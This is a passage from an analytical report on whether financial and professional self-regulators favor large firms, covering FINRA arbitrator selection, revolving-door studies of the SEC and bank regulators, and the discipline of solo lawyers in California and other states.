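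This is unusually good evidence on the effect of self-regulation because it compares the same forum under more and less SRO control. It counts against the idea that an industry-funded body will favor its members whenever it has discretion. It doesn't entirely clear the NASD, which wrote the new rules that seem to have helped brokerages. But the new system was meant to reassure investors, and it came from a task force the NASD had set up partly to answer complaints of bias.

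Egan and colleagues' more recent data give much weaker support for an advantage of large firms over small ones. They compared firms that had faced more customer arbitrations than the median firm with firms that had faced fewer, which is a reasonable proxy for size. After controlling for other case features, the more experienced firms had arbitrators who were 0.3 percentage points less generous, with a margin of error from about 2.7 points less generous to 2.1 points more generous. Without those controls, the difference was 1.8 points, still not statistically significant. Egan and colleagues call this "modest evidence" that experience helps, which seems too strong.

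The customer's lawyer made a much bigger difference. Customers who hired a member of the Public Investors Arbitration Bar Association, a group of lawyers who specialize in these cases, got arbitrators who were about 8 points more generous. Hiring any other lawyer made no measurable difference. That estimate of 8 points may be too high, because specialists can pick the strongest claims, and big awards in those cases would make the arbitrators look more generous than they are. But even half that would exceed any plausible effect of the brokerage's experience.

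One reason may be that a small brokerage can buy the knowledge it lacks. The consulting firm J.S. Held sells rankings of arbitrators based on more than 35 years of awards, with details of how each arbitrator has ruled in cases involving particular brokerages and lawyers (*Disputes & Litigation Consulting*). A small brokerage can also hire a defense lawyer who has worked on dozens of these cases. Customers could do the same, but many don't know that the choice of arbitrator matters.

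Both sets of results may be right. Kondo's disputes date from 1991 to 2004, and for several of those years firms that kept good records on arbitrators could use them to strike as many as they wanted. Since 2007, a limit on strikes has made such records less useful. Large firms could have had an advantage in the 1990s that has since mostly disappeared, but nobody seems to have tested this by comparing large and small brokerages before and after 2007.

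Large firms don't always win. An arbitration panel once awarded the chipmaker STMicroelectronics more than $400 million from the Swiss bank Credit Suisse, at the time the largest award in the forum's history. Credit Suisse argued in court that one arbitrator was likely to be biased against it because he had done so much work for claimants, but the award stood. As a multinational company, STMicroelectronics was not a typical customer, and it presumably chose its arbitrators with care.

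Repeat players also seem to do well in forums that no securities regulator runs. *Lessons From "Arbitration Nation"* (2019), a lawyer's summary of a study of more than 40,000 consumer arbitrations at four other organizations, reports that these arbitrations favored repeat players. Two of the four organizations, the American Arbitration Association and JAMS, choose arbitrators in much the same way as FINRA. If companies have a similar advantage at those two, their advantage at FINRA more likely comes from how parties choose arbitrators than from FINRA's dependence on its members.

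### Claims that settle before an award

Most public argument about bias has concerned simpler statistics, such as how often customers win and how much of their claim they recover. These can mislead because firms settle many claims before arbitrators decide them. Suppose a large and a small brokerage each face 100 claims, 50 strong ones with an 80% chance of success and 50 weak ones with a 20% chance. The small firm fights all of them. The large firm's experienced lawyers recognize the strong claims and settle 40 of the 50 for what they are worth.

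| | Small brokerage | Large brokerage |
|---|---|---|
| Strong claims that reach an award | 50 | 10 |
| Weak claims that reach an award | 50 | 50 |
| Expected customer wins | 50 | 18 |
| Customers' win rate | 50% | 30% |

The large brokerage has treated its customers at least as well, and 40 of them got their money without a hearing, yet customers appear to do far worse against it. The win rate would be the same if the brokerage had instead used its resources to pressure people with strong claims into accepting a fifth of what they were owed. Only the settlement amounts could distinguish the two cases, and the parties usually keep those private.

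SIFMA, the securities industry's trade group, defended arbitration in its *White Paper on Arbitration in the Securities Industry* (2007). The paper disputed a critical study by O'Neal and Solin that relied on outcome statistics, and maintained that the statistics show no bias toward the industry. It also argued that investors are far more likely to get a decision on the full facts in arbitration than in court. That would be an advantage, since judges can dismiss a case before hearing the evidence. But this argument concerns arbitration as a whole, and investors could get a full hearing against every brokerage and still do worse against the large ones.

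Settlements are much less of a problem for Egan and colleagues' comparison of arbitrators on the same list. A claim may be weak because the brokerage settled the strong ones, but it is equally weak for all ten arbitrators on the list, so its weakness can't explain why an industry-friendly one is chosen.

Settlements could still affect the result, because a brokerage learns who is on the panel before the hearing. It may settle if the arbitrators are generous and go ahead if they are strict. Strict arbitrators would then be overrepresented in the cases that reach an award, even if nobody had used their strikes well. This probably doesn't explain the whole effect. When the 2007 change reduced the number of strikes, brokerages should have drawn more generous panels and had more reason to settle, so this kind of selection should have persisted or grown, but the effect fell by more than half.

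Any bias in awards would also affect settlements, because both sides negotiate based on what they expect a panel to award. If customers with a $240,000 claim expect to win 53% of it instead of 61%, they should accept about $19,000 less to settle. So if large firms got friendlier panels than small ones, they would also pay less in settlements. A study that counted only awards would miss most of the money at stake.

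Winning an award also doesn't guarantee collecting it. In 23% of the cases in Choi and colleagues' sample, at least one of the brokers or firms the customer sued failed to appear. Customers usually win these cases by default, but the authors question how often they get paid. Firms that don't appear are probably small or out of business, which inflates customers' win rate against small firms.

If customers won 50% of what they claimed from small firms but had only a 70% chance of collecting, they would receive 35% of their claims on average. If they won 40% from large firms and always collected, they would receive the full 40%, more than from small firms despite doing worse in the hearings. These numbers are made up, but they suggest that a study of investors' outcomes should measure what investors collect after the award.

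### Arbitrators with ties to the industry

Critics have focused more on arbitrators' backgrounds than on strikes. Choi, Fisch and Pritchard (2010), in *Attorneys as Arbitrators*, studied 422 randomly chosen arbitrators and the 6,724 awards they helped decide from 1992 to 2006. About 82% of the public arbitrators were lawyers, and some of them represented brokerages in other arbitrations. Customers received significantly less from panels that included these lawyers, mainly when one of them was the chair. Lawyers who represented investors in other arbitrations were no more generous than other arbitrators. In 2008 FINRA stopped classifying lawyers as public if their firms had earned $50,000 or more a year from representing the industry in customer disputes.

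In the authors' 2014 study, about a fifth of public arbitrators had worked in the securities industry or done recent work for it. Those ties had no significant effect on awards across the whole sample. They did significantly reduce awards when the arbitrator held the second public seat and the customer had no lawyer, but not when the customer had one. The result for customers without a lawyer rests on very few cases. Only 13% of the 417 customers, or about 54, had no lawyer, and if a fifth of those had an arbitrator with industry ties in the second seat, there were about ten.

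This study found that any lawyer helped, while Egan and colleagues found that only specialists did, but the two studies measure different things. An arbitrator's industry employment appears on the disclosure form that each side receives, so an ordinary lawyer can spot it and strike the name. Finding out that an arbitrator has been stingy in past awards takes more research.

Since 2011, customers whose cases go to three-person panels have been able to choose a panel with no industry arbitrator. Comparing results from these all-public panels with those from mixed ones is a poor test of the reform, because the customers who choose all-public panels differ from those who don't. Suppose the type of panel has no effect, and customers win 50% of the time with a specialist lawyer and 30% of the time without one. If specialists handled 80% of the all-public cases and 40% of the mixed ones, the reform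 would still appear to help, because customers would win 46% of the all-public cases and 38% of the mixed ones.

A better test would check whether awards on large claims rose relative to awards on small ones after 2011. A single public arbitrator has always decided the small claims, so the reform did not affect them. The test should include every customer with a large claim, whether or not they used the new option. Ideally, it would also separate large brokerages from small ones, since removing industry arbitrators should matter most for the firms those arbitrators were likely to favor.

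Removing industry members from panels may have only a modest effect, because public arbitrators also compete for work and need the brokerage's approval to get their next case. Industry experience doesn't always favor the industry, either. Egan and colleagues found that arbitrators who had faced customer complaints gave lower awards, while those whom a brokerage had fired gave higher ones. Former regulators also gave higher awards. In Choi and colleagues' later sample, awards were much higher when both public arbitrators had worked as regulators, prosecutors or compliance officers.

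### Changing how the parties choose

Egan and colleagues used their model to estimate how several changes would affect the average award. By their estimate, two changes that seem helpful to customers would lower it.

| Change | Effect on the average award, in points of the amount claimed |
|---|---|
| Six strikes instead of four | −6 |
| Fifteen names instead of ten | +3.7 |
| Both of these together | −0.7 |
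| Double arbitrators' pay | −6 |
| Cut arbitrators' pay by a quarter | about +1 |

Extra strikes help the side that knows how to use them more. Higher pay gives arbitrators more to lose if a brokerage strikes their name, though it might also attract better arbitrators. A longer list helps customers because the same number of strikes removes a smaller share of the generous arbitrators. In 2017 FINRA lengthened the list of public arbitrators to 15 and raised the number of strikes from four to six, and the model predicts that the two changes nearly cancel out.

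If customers were as well informed as brokerages, more strikes would instead make outcomes more predictable by leaving only moderate arbitrators. The same rule can therefore help or hurt customers, depending on what they know. The researchers fitted their model partly to the 2007 change, so its predictions about strikes are better supported than those about pay, which no reform in the data tested separately.

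Random assignment would remove the advantage that repeat players have in choosing arbitrators. It would also make outcomes less predictable, because customers and firms could no longer strike arbitrators with extreme views. In the model, the standard deviation of awards is about 24% lower under the present system than under random assignment. A retired customer who has lost most of her savings might accept a somewhat lower average award to avoid that risk.

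FINRA reopened the debate over its arbitration rules in 2026 by asking for comments on possible changes. Robert Cook, its chief executive, said that some of them, including those on punitive damages, would historically have affected a very small share of cases, according to Schmitz (2026), in *FINRA President And CEO Robert Cook Provides Update On 'FINRA Forward'*. A panel awards punitive damages on top of the customer's losses to punish serious misconduct. Cook also asked anyone seeking changes that regulators had previously declined to make to explain why circumstances now justified them.

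The number of cases in which arbitrators award punitive damages is a poor guide to their importance, because the risk of such an award also affects settlements. If a brokerage faces a 2% chance of having to pay $1 million in punitive damages, it should be willing to offer $20,000 more to settle. Limiting these awards would reduce the offers in all such cases, including the 98% that would end without punitive damages.

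A limit would probably also help large brokerages more than small ones. A customer gains little from winning a punitive award against a small firm that can't pay $1 million, but can collect the full amount from a firm with billions in revenue. The present selection system already reduces the biggest awards the most. In Egan and colleagues' model, random assignment would barely change awards near the bottom of the range, but it would raise those near the top from 73% of the amount claimed to 89%.

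## Does the revolving door soften enforcement against large firms?

A regulator's staff may want to please the companies that could hire them next, just as arbitrators have a reason to please the brokerages that help choose them for their next case. An attorney who investigates brokerages can often earn more by working for one, or for a law firm that defends them. This movement between regulators and the firms they regulate, known as the revolving door, could weaken or strengthen enforcement.

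### Two opposite predictions

The revolving door's effect on enforcement depends on why firms hire the regulator's staff. If firms want influence over the regulator, or are rewarding past favors, staff who hope to join them have an incentive to be lenient. Economists call this the quid pro quo or rent-seeking view. But if firms want people who know the rules and can handle difficult cases, ambitious staff have an incentive to enforce the rules aggressively, to build and demonstrate their expertise. This is the human capital or "schooling" view.

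Large firms matter on either view because they have more jobs to offer. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, looked at 224 former SEC employees who had business before the SEC between 2005 and 2010. More than a third of them represented 16 financial, legal or consulting firms, according to InvestmentNews' *Revolving-door study of SEC cites ethics-advice record* (2012). Brezis and Cariolle found that, among the 20 biggest diversified American banks, the top five were more likely to hire the regulators with the most "bureaucratic capital", roughly the value of what an official has gained in government.

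A hypothetical example shows how the revolving door could lead to large and small firms being disciplined differently. An attorney could earn $100,000 a year more in the private sector. If she presses a case hard, she will impress law firms but annoy the firm she is investigating, which might otherwise hire her.

| Effect of pressing hard | Case against a large firm | Case against a small firm |
|---|---|---|
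| Chance of a law-firm job | +4 points | +1 point |
| Chance of a job at the firm itself | −6 points | 0 |
| Net change | −2 points | +1 point |
| Expected value to her, per year | −$2,000 | +$1,000 |

She does better by going easy on the large firm and being tough on the small one. But if annoying the large firm lost her only 1 point instead of 6, she would gain a net 3 points by being tough on it, and she would have more reason to be tough on the large firm than on the small one. The revolving door could therefore make enforcement against large firms weaker than enforcement against small ones, stronger, or no different.

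### Government lawyers who joined defense firms

The most detailed evidence on securities enforcement comes from deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* They traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting, filed between 1990 and 2007. By the end of the study, 31% of the lawyers had joined private law firms, 11% had left for other employers and 58% were still at the SEC. The researchers measured toughness by how much money the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings accompanied the case, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive.

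SEC lawyers who later joined law firms were no more lenient than the others. In cases where the SEC collected money, they collected more. They were not clearly more or less likely to have a criminal case alongside the SEC's or to charge the chief executive. Those who went to firms that often defend clients against the SEC were tougher on all three measures. If a lawyer's next employer had defended two of the cases in the sample instead of one, the SEC collected 28% more, was 6.8% more likely to have a criminal case alongside its own, and was 7.4% more likely to charge the chief executive, though this last estimate falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

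The specialist firms may have hired the best lawyers, who would have got tough results whatever their career plans. The pattern remained when DeHaan and colleagues controlled for experience, an elite education and the likelihood of leaving the SEC, but these are rough measures of talent. The distinction matters less for the question of leniency, because under either explanation the lawyers with the most to gain from pleasing defense firms were not the lenient ones.

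A few of their results look like favoritism. Among lawyers who later joined specialist firms, those based in Washington, where contacts at the SEC's headquarters are easiest to make, were less likely to have criminal cases brought alongside their SEC cases. Lawyers in their last year at the SEC charged chief executives less often, but this difference disappeared when the researchers compared the early and late cases of the same 15 people. The researchers ran so many tests that one or two would probably give results like these by chance. None of the lawyers joined a law firm they had opposed in one of these cases.

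An average can also obscure a few serious failures. According to *Revolving Regulators*, a report by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), the SEC's inspector general identified cases in which the revolving door appeared to have helped ward off enforcement or other oversight, including those of the investment bank Bear Stearns and Allen Stanford's Ponzi scheme.

The selection problem applies here too, since the SEC doesn't disclose which investigations it drops. DeHaan and colleagues reasoned that the SEC has little choice about pursuing a scandal that is already in the news, so any favoritism in those cases should show up as milder charges. They found no sign of it. But publicity also makes it risky to bring mild charges, so the result is weak evidence about obscure cases, where a lawyer could drop the matter without anyone noticing.

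Miller and Curry (2026) found the opposite in a newer study that linked federal prosecutors' careers to the outcomes of white-collar criminal cases. Prosecutors who later left for private practice had been more lenient toward corporate defendants than those who stayed, most clearly in cases involving big law firms. This pattern could favor large companies, because they are more likely to hire big law firms. DeHaan and colleagues' result may therefore not extend to other government lawyers, even those who make a similar career move.

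### Bank supervisors and the firms that hire them

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, tested the two views on a much larger group. They collected about 35,000 online résumés of people who had worked for American bank regulators and compared their job moves with each regulator's enforcement activity by state and year. If banks reward leniency with jobs, fewer workers should leave regulators for the private sector when enforcement is strict.

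The researchers estimate that a one-standard-deviation rise in enforcement increased the share of people leaving the regulators by about 0.3 percentage points, compared with an average of about 3% a year. Many more people also joined the regulators at such times. An earlier study by the same three economists and Sumit Agarwal, which compared federal and state supervisors of the same banks, also found that more state supervisors left for the private sector when they gave harsher ratings.

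This is weak evidence about individuals, and Lucca and colleagues call their test "admittedly naïve". A crackdown makes banks want to hire more people who understand the rules, so more staff could leave regulators for banks even if some of them had gone easy on their future employers.

They also point out that, under the schooling view, regulators have a reason to favor complicated rules, because such rules make their expertise worth more. Complicated rules would hurt small firms most. A reporting rule that costs every firm $50,000 a year costs $5,000 per representative at a firm with 10 representatives, but only $10 at a firm with 5,000. The revolving door could thus disadvantage small firms even if staff enforced every rule impartially.

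Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, looked instead at the firms that hire former regulators. They studied executives at financial firms from 2001 to 2015 who had worked for any of six regulators, including FINRA and the SEC. When a firm announced such a hire, its shares rose on average 0.6% more than its industry's. Investors evidently valued these hires, but they could have been expecting either favors or better management.

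Changes at firms that hired from their own regulator are consistent with better management. In the quarter after the hire, firm-specific share-price volatility fell by about 7.5% of its average level. Firms also reduced their leverage. Neither change followed when a firm hired from an agency that did not regulate it. Shive and Forster found little evidence of lower fines or less regulatory activity in the two years before and after a hire, and concluded that any favors firms received were not flagrant. However, they could see only public enforcement, and most of their results were weaker for FINRA, the SEC and the futures regulator than for bank supervisors.

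Audit firms show a similar pattern. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects American auditors. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Audit Firms Benefit from PCAOB Hires by Improving Audit Quality* describes a study of 104 of the board's former inspection staff who took senior jobs at the 11 largest audit firms. Firms with more deficiencies in their inspections hired more of these people, and inspections found fewer deficiencies only after the year of the hire. That delay suggests the new staff were improving the audits, because a favor from former colleagues could have worked immediately.

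### Credit analysts who joined companies they had rated

The clearest evidence of favoritism comes from private credit rating agencies, which assess how likely companies are to repay their debts. In *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) studied analysts who left to work for companies they had rated, and compared their agencies' ratings of those companies with other agencies' ratings. For example, if an agency raises a company's rating from BBB to A shortly before the company hires the agency's analyst, while a rival agency keeps it at BBB, the company's finances are unlikely to explain the upgrade.

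The researchers found that analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers before changing jobs, but found no evidence that they did so for other companies. According to deHaan and colleagues, an earlier version of the study found that these analysts tended to be tough raters until their last year. That would reconcile the two views. An analyst would first build a reputation by being strict, then favor one company once she had a particular job in mind.

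Other research on analysts also found both incentives. *The Job Rating Game* (2019), on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, estimates that ratings became 38% to 44% more accurate with each standard deviation increase in an analyst's chance of being hired by an underwriting bank, which sells new securities to investors. It also reports some evidence of capture. Banning such moves could therefore prevent some favors but make ratings less accurate overall.

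### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Whose careers | New employer | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| deHaan and colleagues | SEC trial lawyers | Law firms that defend against the SEC | Tougher cases |
| Miller and Curry | Federal prosecutors | Private practice | More leniency toward companies |
| Lucca and colleagues | Bank regulators | Private sector | More departures when enforcement was strict |
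| Shive and Forster | Staff of six financial regulators | Regulated firms | Less risk, little sign of lower fines |
| Cornaggia and colleagues | Credit analysts | Companies they had rated | Inflated ratings for the new employer |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in who the new employer is. A higher penalty hurts the defendant much more than its law firm, and a tough SEC brings defense lawyers more business. An SEC lawyer can therefore be tough on a company without offending the law firms most likely to hire her. An analyst who downgrades her future employer, however, raises that employer's borrowing costs. Brokerages also hire directly from regulators, so the analysts may be a better comparison than the SEC lawyers for staff who want those jobs.

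Favoritism is also easier to hide in some decisions than in others. A rating is largely one team's opinion, and outsiders can rarely prove that it is one step too high. An SEC penalty must get past supervisors, defense lawyers and usually a judge, any of whom might question an unusual discount. The earliest decisions in an investigation are more like ratings, because a junior lawyer can often let a case lapse by describing the evidence as thin.

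The studies also measure different things. Lucca and colleagues counted departures, and Shive and Forster mostly studied what happened at the new employer. Both results could hold even if a few regulators did favors for particular firms. Only the studies of SEC lawyers, prosecutors and credit analysts link each person's decisions to the job that person later took, and two of those three found evidence of leniency.

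### What post-employment restrictions do

Many governments try to limit these incentives with a cooling-off period. For one year after leaving, senior federal officials in the United States may not contact their former agency to influence it. The rule applies to anyone whose base salary reaches a fixed threshold, so an official can avoid it by earning slightly less.

Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, found that many officials keep their salaries just below the threshold that triggers a post-employment restriction. Using federal payroll records from 2004 to 2021, they identified 35 agencies where salaries clustered there. In those agencies, about 31% of employees responded to the incentive to stay below the threshold, giving up roughly $11,000 a year. Losing about $22,000 over two years is worthwhile for an official if the restriction would have reduced her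 first year's private pay by more than that. The SEC was exempt until 2013, and salaries there began to cluster only after the exemption ended, which makes it hard to attribute the clustering to a quirk of government pay scales.

The employees who stayed below the threshold had earned more promotions and bigger raises than their colleagues, but accepted fewer as they approached it. So a rule meant to discipline senior officials also kept some of the most capable people out of senior jobs. A restriction based on an official's duties would be harder to avoid this way.

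It is less clear whether the prospect of private jobs made these agencies lenient. Agencies with clustering imposed 51% fewer paperwork regulations than others, which Kalmenovitz and colleagues interpret as a sign of capture. They acknowledge that something else about the agencies could explain it. An agency can also have few rules and enforce them strictly. In separate research, Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang found that agency heads who moved between government and industry oversaw more rules and issued more enforcement actions than those who did not.

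The estimated benefits of restrictions are small. In the July 2023 draft, Kalmenovitz and colleagues calculated that abolishing the one-year rule would increase leniency by 1.3% and recruitment by 0.1%. According to Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door* (2023), they had estimated in an April draft that abolishing it would increase leniency by almost 3%, and that doubling the restrictions would reduce leniency by 2% and the supply of recruits by only 0.14%. The shift between drafts suggests that none of these figures is precise. They also come from a model that measures leniency by the cost of complying with regulations, so they don't show what a longer ban would do to fines.

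Bank regulators already have trouble keeping staff. About 88% of the people who joined in 1988 stayed at least three years, compared with 64% of those who joined two decades later, and people with advanced degrees left about two years sooner than others. Lucca and colleagues warn in *Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Liberty Street Economics, 2015) that tighter revolving-door restrictions could make this worse unless regulators improve other incentives, such as pay. *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) argues for tailoring restrictions to the agency an official leaves and the job they take next. The contrast between lawyers and credit analysts supports that approach.

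### FINRA's own staff

No published study appears to have linked the careers of FINRA's staff to the cases they handled. Shive and Forster's sample includes executives who had worked at FINRA, but it combines them with people from other agencies and was drawn from the firms that hired them. The federal payroll data don't cover FINRA's employees because it is a private organization.

People move in both directions between FINRA and the firms it regulates. Within a few weeks in 2018, FINRA's former head of member regulation joined Merrill Lynch, FINRA hired Charles Schwab's chief compliance officer to run that department, and the chief executive of the brokerage Janney Montgomery Scott joined FINRA's board. A defense lawyer who once worked for the NASD lists these moves in an article (Lexology 2018). He calls the idea that FINRA does whatever its former staff suggest "absurd" and complains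 that critics have not substantiated their claims. He is right that a list of job changes proves nothing about leniency, but there is no good evidence for his view either, and his firm sells its knowledge of FINRA to clients.

FINRA's *Revolving Door Rules* restrict former officers and employees from contacting FINRA on someone else's behalf to influence it. A former officer must also wait a year before representing someone in front of a FINRA adjudicator. These rules address what people do after they leave, so they would not stop an attorney from going easy on a brokerage while at FINRA and then taking a job at that brokerage that involves no contact with former colleagues.

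FINRA could commission the missing study using its own personnel records and case files. The files would show who recommended dropping each case, which deHaan and colleagues could not see at the SEC. The study could compare an attorney's cases against their eventual employer with the same attorney's cases against similar firms. This would help distinguish favoring one firm from being lenient in general.

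### A size gap or a general bias?

The revolving door could make regulators softer on all firms without favoring large ones. DeHaan and colleagues came closest to testing for such favoritism by checking whether the link between a lawyer's next job and case outcomes differed for targets in the S&P 500, an index of the largest American companies. They found no consistent difference. This evidence is useful, but every target was a company accused of false accounting, and even the smaller ones were often much bigger than a typical FINRA member.

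They did find that the SEC charged chief executives more often at smaller companies, after controlling for the lawyers' later jobs. This resembles Gadinis's finding that the SEC charged individuals more often in small-firm cases. Differences in the defendants' roles could again explain the pattern, but the revolving door doesn't. The lawyers' careers also offer little support for Gadinis's tentative evidence that officials favored big firms in desirable locations. Lawyers who later joined specialist law firms were no softer on companies near their own SEC office, and their cases were more likely to have a parallel criminal case.

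Large firms may benefit more from regulators who have already left. The SEC collected less money when the defending law firms employed more of its former lawyers, although this had no effect on criminal proceedings or charges against chief executives. Former SEC lawyers might have influence over old colleagues, or they might just be good at the job. Either way, the firms that benefit are those that can pay for them, which will more often be large.

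Regulators also hire people from the industry they oversee. McCombs School of Business' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?* reports that SEC accountants were less likely to notice errors in a company's accounts if their former employer had audited them. The bias faded with experience at the SEC. DeHaan and colleagues found no comparable effect among lawyers who had come from private firms. If a similar bias exists at FINRA, it probably favors large brokerages, because they employ most representatives and so are likely to have the most former employees on FINRA's staff.

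The evidence of favoritism is strongest for regulators who favor one prospective employer. Large firms hire more former regulators, so they probably receive more of these favors, but the effect on the average case should be small. If one in 20 cases against large firms were handled by someone who later joined the firm, and that person reduced the fine by 30%, the average large-firm fine would fall by only 1.5%. The gap Gadinis found in permanent bars was far bigger, so most of it must have another cause.

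This reasoning is less reassuring about senior officials. A staff attorney can do a favor in one case, but a head of enforcement can decide that a whole category of violations isn't worth pursuing. If large firms commit most of those violations, one person's hope of a job could affect hundreds of cases. The studies of trial lawyers wouldn't include these cases, because they would never reach a trial lawyer.

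## Do self-regulators in law, pharmaceuticals and chemicals show the same pattern?

Small brokerages face more FINRA cases per representative than large ones, and before 2008 the SEC was more likely to ban small-firm defendants for similar violations. Finance could be a special case, since its regulators have to worry about disrupting markets. Lawyers, drug companies and chemical manufacturers have their own systems of discipline, with different complainants and very different penalties. Lawyers offer the closest comparison, because many work alone and many others in firms with hundreds of colleagues.

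### Lawyers who practice alone

American lawyers largely fund their own disciplinary systems, but a court usually makes the final decision. In California, the State Bar investigates and prosecutes lawyers, mostly using fees that lawyers pay. It acts as an arm of the state's Supreme Court, as the California Assembly Judiciary Committee explains, and full-time judges hear the cases. California has nearly 200,000 active lawyers, so a firm with 1,000 of them would account for only about 0.5% of the payers. If large firms get lenient treatment in California, it is probably not because the State Bar depends on their money.

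In Section 6095.1 of the Business and Professions Code, California's legislature required the State Bar to study whether it disciplined solo practitioners and small firms disproportionately, using figures from April 2000 to March 2001. The section defined a small firm as one with ten lawyers or fewer. Solo and small-firm lawyers made up nearly 95% of those investigated and more than 97% of those prosecuted, according to the Daily Journal's *State Bar Issues Discipline Report* (2001). Lawyers from larger firms therefore made up just over 5% of those investigated but under 3% of those prosecuted, which means that a solo or small-firm lawyer under investigation was at least 1.7 times as likely to be prosecuted as one from a larger firm.

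The State Bar's consultant nevertheless found no evidence of unfair targeting, according to an article in the California Bar Journal. Both findings can be true because the legal test allows more proceedings against small practices if they draw correspondingly more complaints. But complaints are a poor measure of misconduct. Critics of the study objected that a large firm can write off a bill or settle confidentially before an unhappy client contacts the State Bar. The law also excluded agreements in lieu of discipline from the count of prosecutions. If large-firm lawyers obtained more of these agreements, the figures would understate how often the State Bar acted against them. FINRA's published cases have a similar gap because they omit its Cautionary Action Letters.

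Figures from elsewhere show a similar imbalance. The national figures come from the law professor Kyle Rozema, as reported in the ABA Journal's *Using data, law prof finds many disciplined lawyers represent consumers*. For Illinois, Illinois Lawyer Now's *Highlights from the Illinois Attorney Registration Disciplinary Commissions 2024 Annual Report* (2025) gives the share of sanctions, and the ARDC's *2024 Annual Report Highlights* gives the share of lawyers. *Ethical Challenges for Small/Sole Practitioners* (Gifford, 2020) reviews Wyoming's disciplinary orders since 2011, and *How to Avoid Becoming an ODC Statistic* (Mills, 2019) gives figures on complaints in Washington, D.C.

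| Place | Group | Share of lawyers | Share of discipline | Rate compared with other lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Solo | 30% | 56% | 3.0 times |
| Illinois, 2024 | Solo | 25% of those in private practice | 60% | 4.5 times |
| Wyoming, since 2011 | One or two lawyers | About 67% | 80% | 2.0 times |
| Washington, D.C., 2018 | Small firms | About 12% | 47% of complaints | 6.5 times |

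The last column is calculated from the other two. The Illinois ratio assumes that every sanctioned lawyer was in private practice, and would be higher if some were not. The Washington ratio covers complaints rather than sanctions. Many of the city's other lawyers work for the government or a single company, so they have few clients who might complain.

### Conduct, complaints or bias?

Solo practitioners often work for individuals, who have few ways to act on a grievance besides complaining to the regulator. A defendant who thinks his lawyer lost the case through laziness may have no other recourse, whereas a company that dislikes its law firm's work can refuse to pay the bill or hire another firm. In Illinois, the areas of practice that most often led to investigations were criminal and family law, where most clients are individuals.

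Working alone also makes some violations more likely. Neglect of a case was the most common grievance in Illinois, at 25%. Most of the lawyers sanctioned there were over 60, and a third of all those disciplined had problems with substance abuse or mental health. In a large firm, a colleague might notice that an ailing partner had missed a deadline and file the papers herself, which would protect the client but also keep the regulator from hearing about the partner.

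Some lawyers may practice alone because of earlier discipline. Rozema (2024), in *Professional Discipline and the Labor Market*, matched employment data on 672,000 lawyers to disciplinary records and found that disciplined lawyers were more likely than similar colleagues to end up in firms with limited oversight. Any who practice alone and offend again add to the number of sanctioned solo practitioners. But this can explain only a small part of the Illinois figures, because 15% of the lawyers sanctioned there had a previous record. Even if all of those were solo practitioners, solos would still make up 53% of the rest (45 of every 85).

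Legal representation also affects how lawyers are disciplined. A newer study for the State Bar of California covered about 122,000 lawyers from 2018 to 2023, according to Charles River Associates' *Calif. bar touts reduction in racial disparity in atty discipline* (2025). Davis Vanguard's *Structural Inequalities Persist in California Attorney Discipline Process* (2025) reports that, in more than 2,000 cases, having a lawyer reduced the chance and severity of discipline. Yet in 2018 only about 15% of white respondents and 14% of Black respondents had one. The State Bar began sending notices that encouraged lawyers to get representation but didn't help them pay for it, and the study found no meaningful increase afterwards.

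The best test of whether solo practitioners are treated more harshly comes from the State Bar of California's *Racial Disparities in Attorney Discipline Fact Sheet* (2019). It describes a study of 116,363 lawyers admitted between 1990 and 2009, which was mainly about race but also compared solo practitioners with other lawyers. Solo practitioners were more likely to be disciplined. The gap shrank substantially after researchers controlled for factors such as the number of complaints and how often the lawyer had counsel, but it remained statistically significant for probation.

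The fact sheet mentions no such remaining gap for disbarment, whereas the big difference at the SEC was in permanent bars. Small numbers don't obviously explain its absence, because disbarment was about as common as probation. Among white men, for example, 1.0% were disbarred or resigned and 0.9% were put on probation.

The controls could also hide some bias. The analysis of race controlled for the number of investigations the State Bar had opened against each lawyer and, according to the *Robertson Report*, the type of allegation. The State Bar itself decides whether to open an investigation. Suppose it investigates 40% of complaints against solo practitioners and 20% of equally serious complaints against others, then disciplines 10% of those it investigates in each group. For every 1,000 complaints against each group, it would discipline 40 solo practitioners and 20 others. If the solo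 analysis also controlled for the number of investigations, it would find no gap.

The newer study suggests this is a real concern. Davis Vanguard reports that 41% of complaints against solo practitioners led to an investigation, compared with 17% at firms with more than 200 lawyers. But the average for all law firms was 36%, and the rate for companies' in-house lawyers was 38%. In-house lawyers have employers who can afford to defend them, so a bias against people with little money doesn't explain why their rate was so close to that of solo practitioners. The rate for government lawyers was 13%, perhaps because people who lose to the government file many weak complaints. Weak complaints could also explain the low rate at the biggest firms, but so could lenient treatment. These percentages don't control for the type of allegation, so they can't show which explanation is right.

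More direct evidence comes from the State Bar itself, which has acknowledged that its investigators focused on "low-hanging fruit", typically solo practitioners and small practices, according to Law360's *The Bar's Unasked Question About Race and Atty Discipline* (2023). It also acknowledged failing to use the long history of complaints against Tom Girardi, a celebrated Los Angeles trial lawyer who went on cheating his clients. This fits the earlier explanation that enforcement staff with limited time prefer cases they can finish quickly.

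One of the State Bar's reforms might make another Girardi harder to catch. In 2020, it archived almost 400,000 cases that were over five years old and had closed without public discipline, so that staff reviewing new complaints could no longer see them. The change was meant to reduce racial disparities, since old and unproven complaints had counted against Black lawyers. But if complaints against a prominent lawyer repeatedly close without public discipline, the pattern would appear in those old files.

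A neutral rule can also catch small practices more often. Banks automatically notify the State Bar when a check bounces on the account where a lawyer keeps clients' money. If a solo practitioner with $10,000 in that account sends a client a $15,000 check before depositing the settlement that is supposed to cover it, the check bounces and the State Bar hears about it. If a large firm with $2 million in its account does the same, the check clears with other clients' money and the bank sends no notice. Christopher Robertson, a law professor who worked for a consultant to the State Bar, told Law360 that punishing bounced checks may just mean punishing lawyers with low balances.

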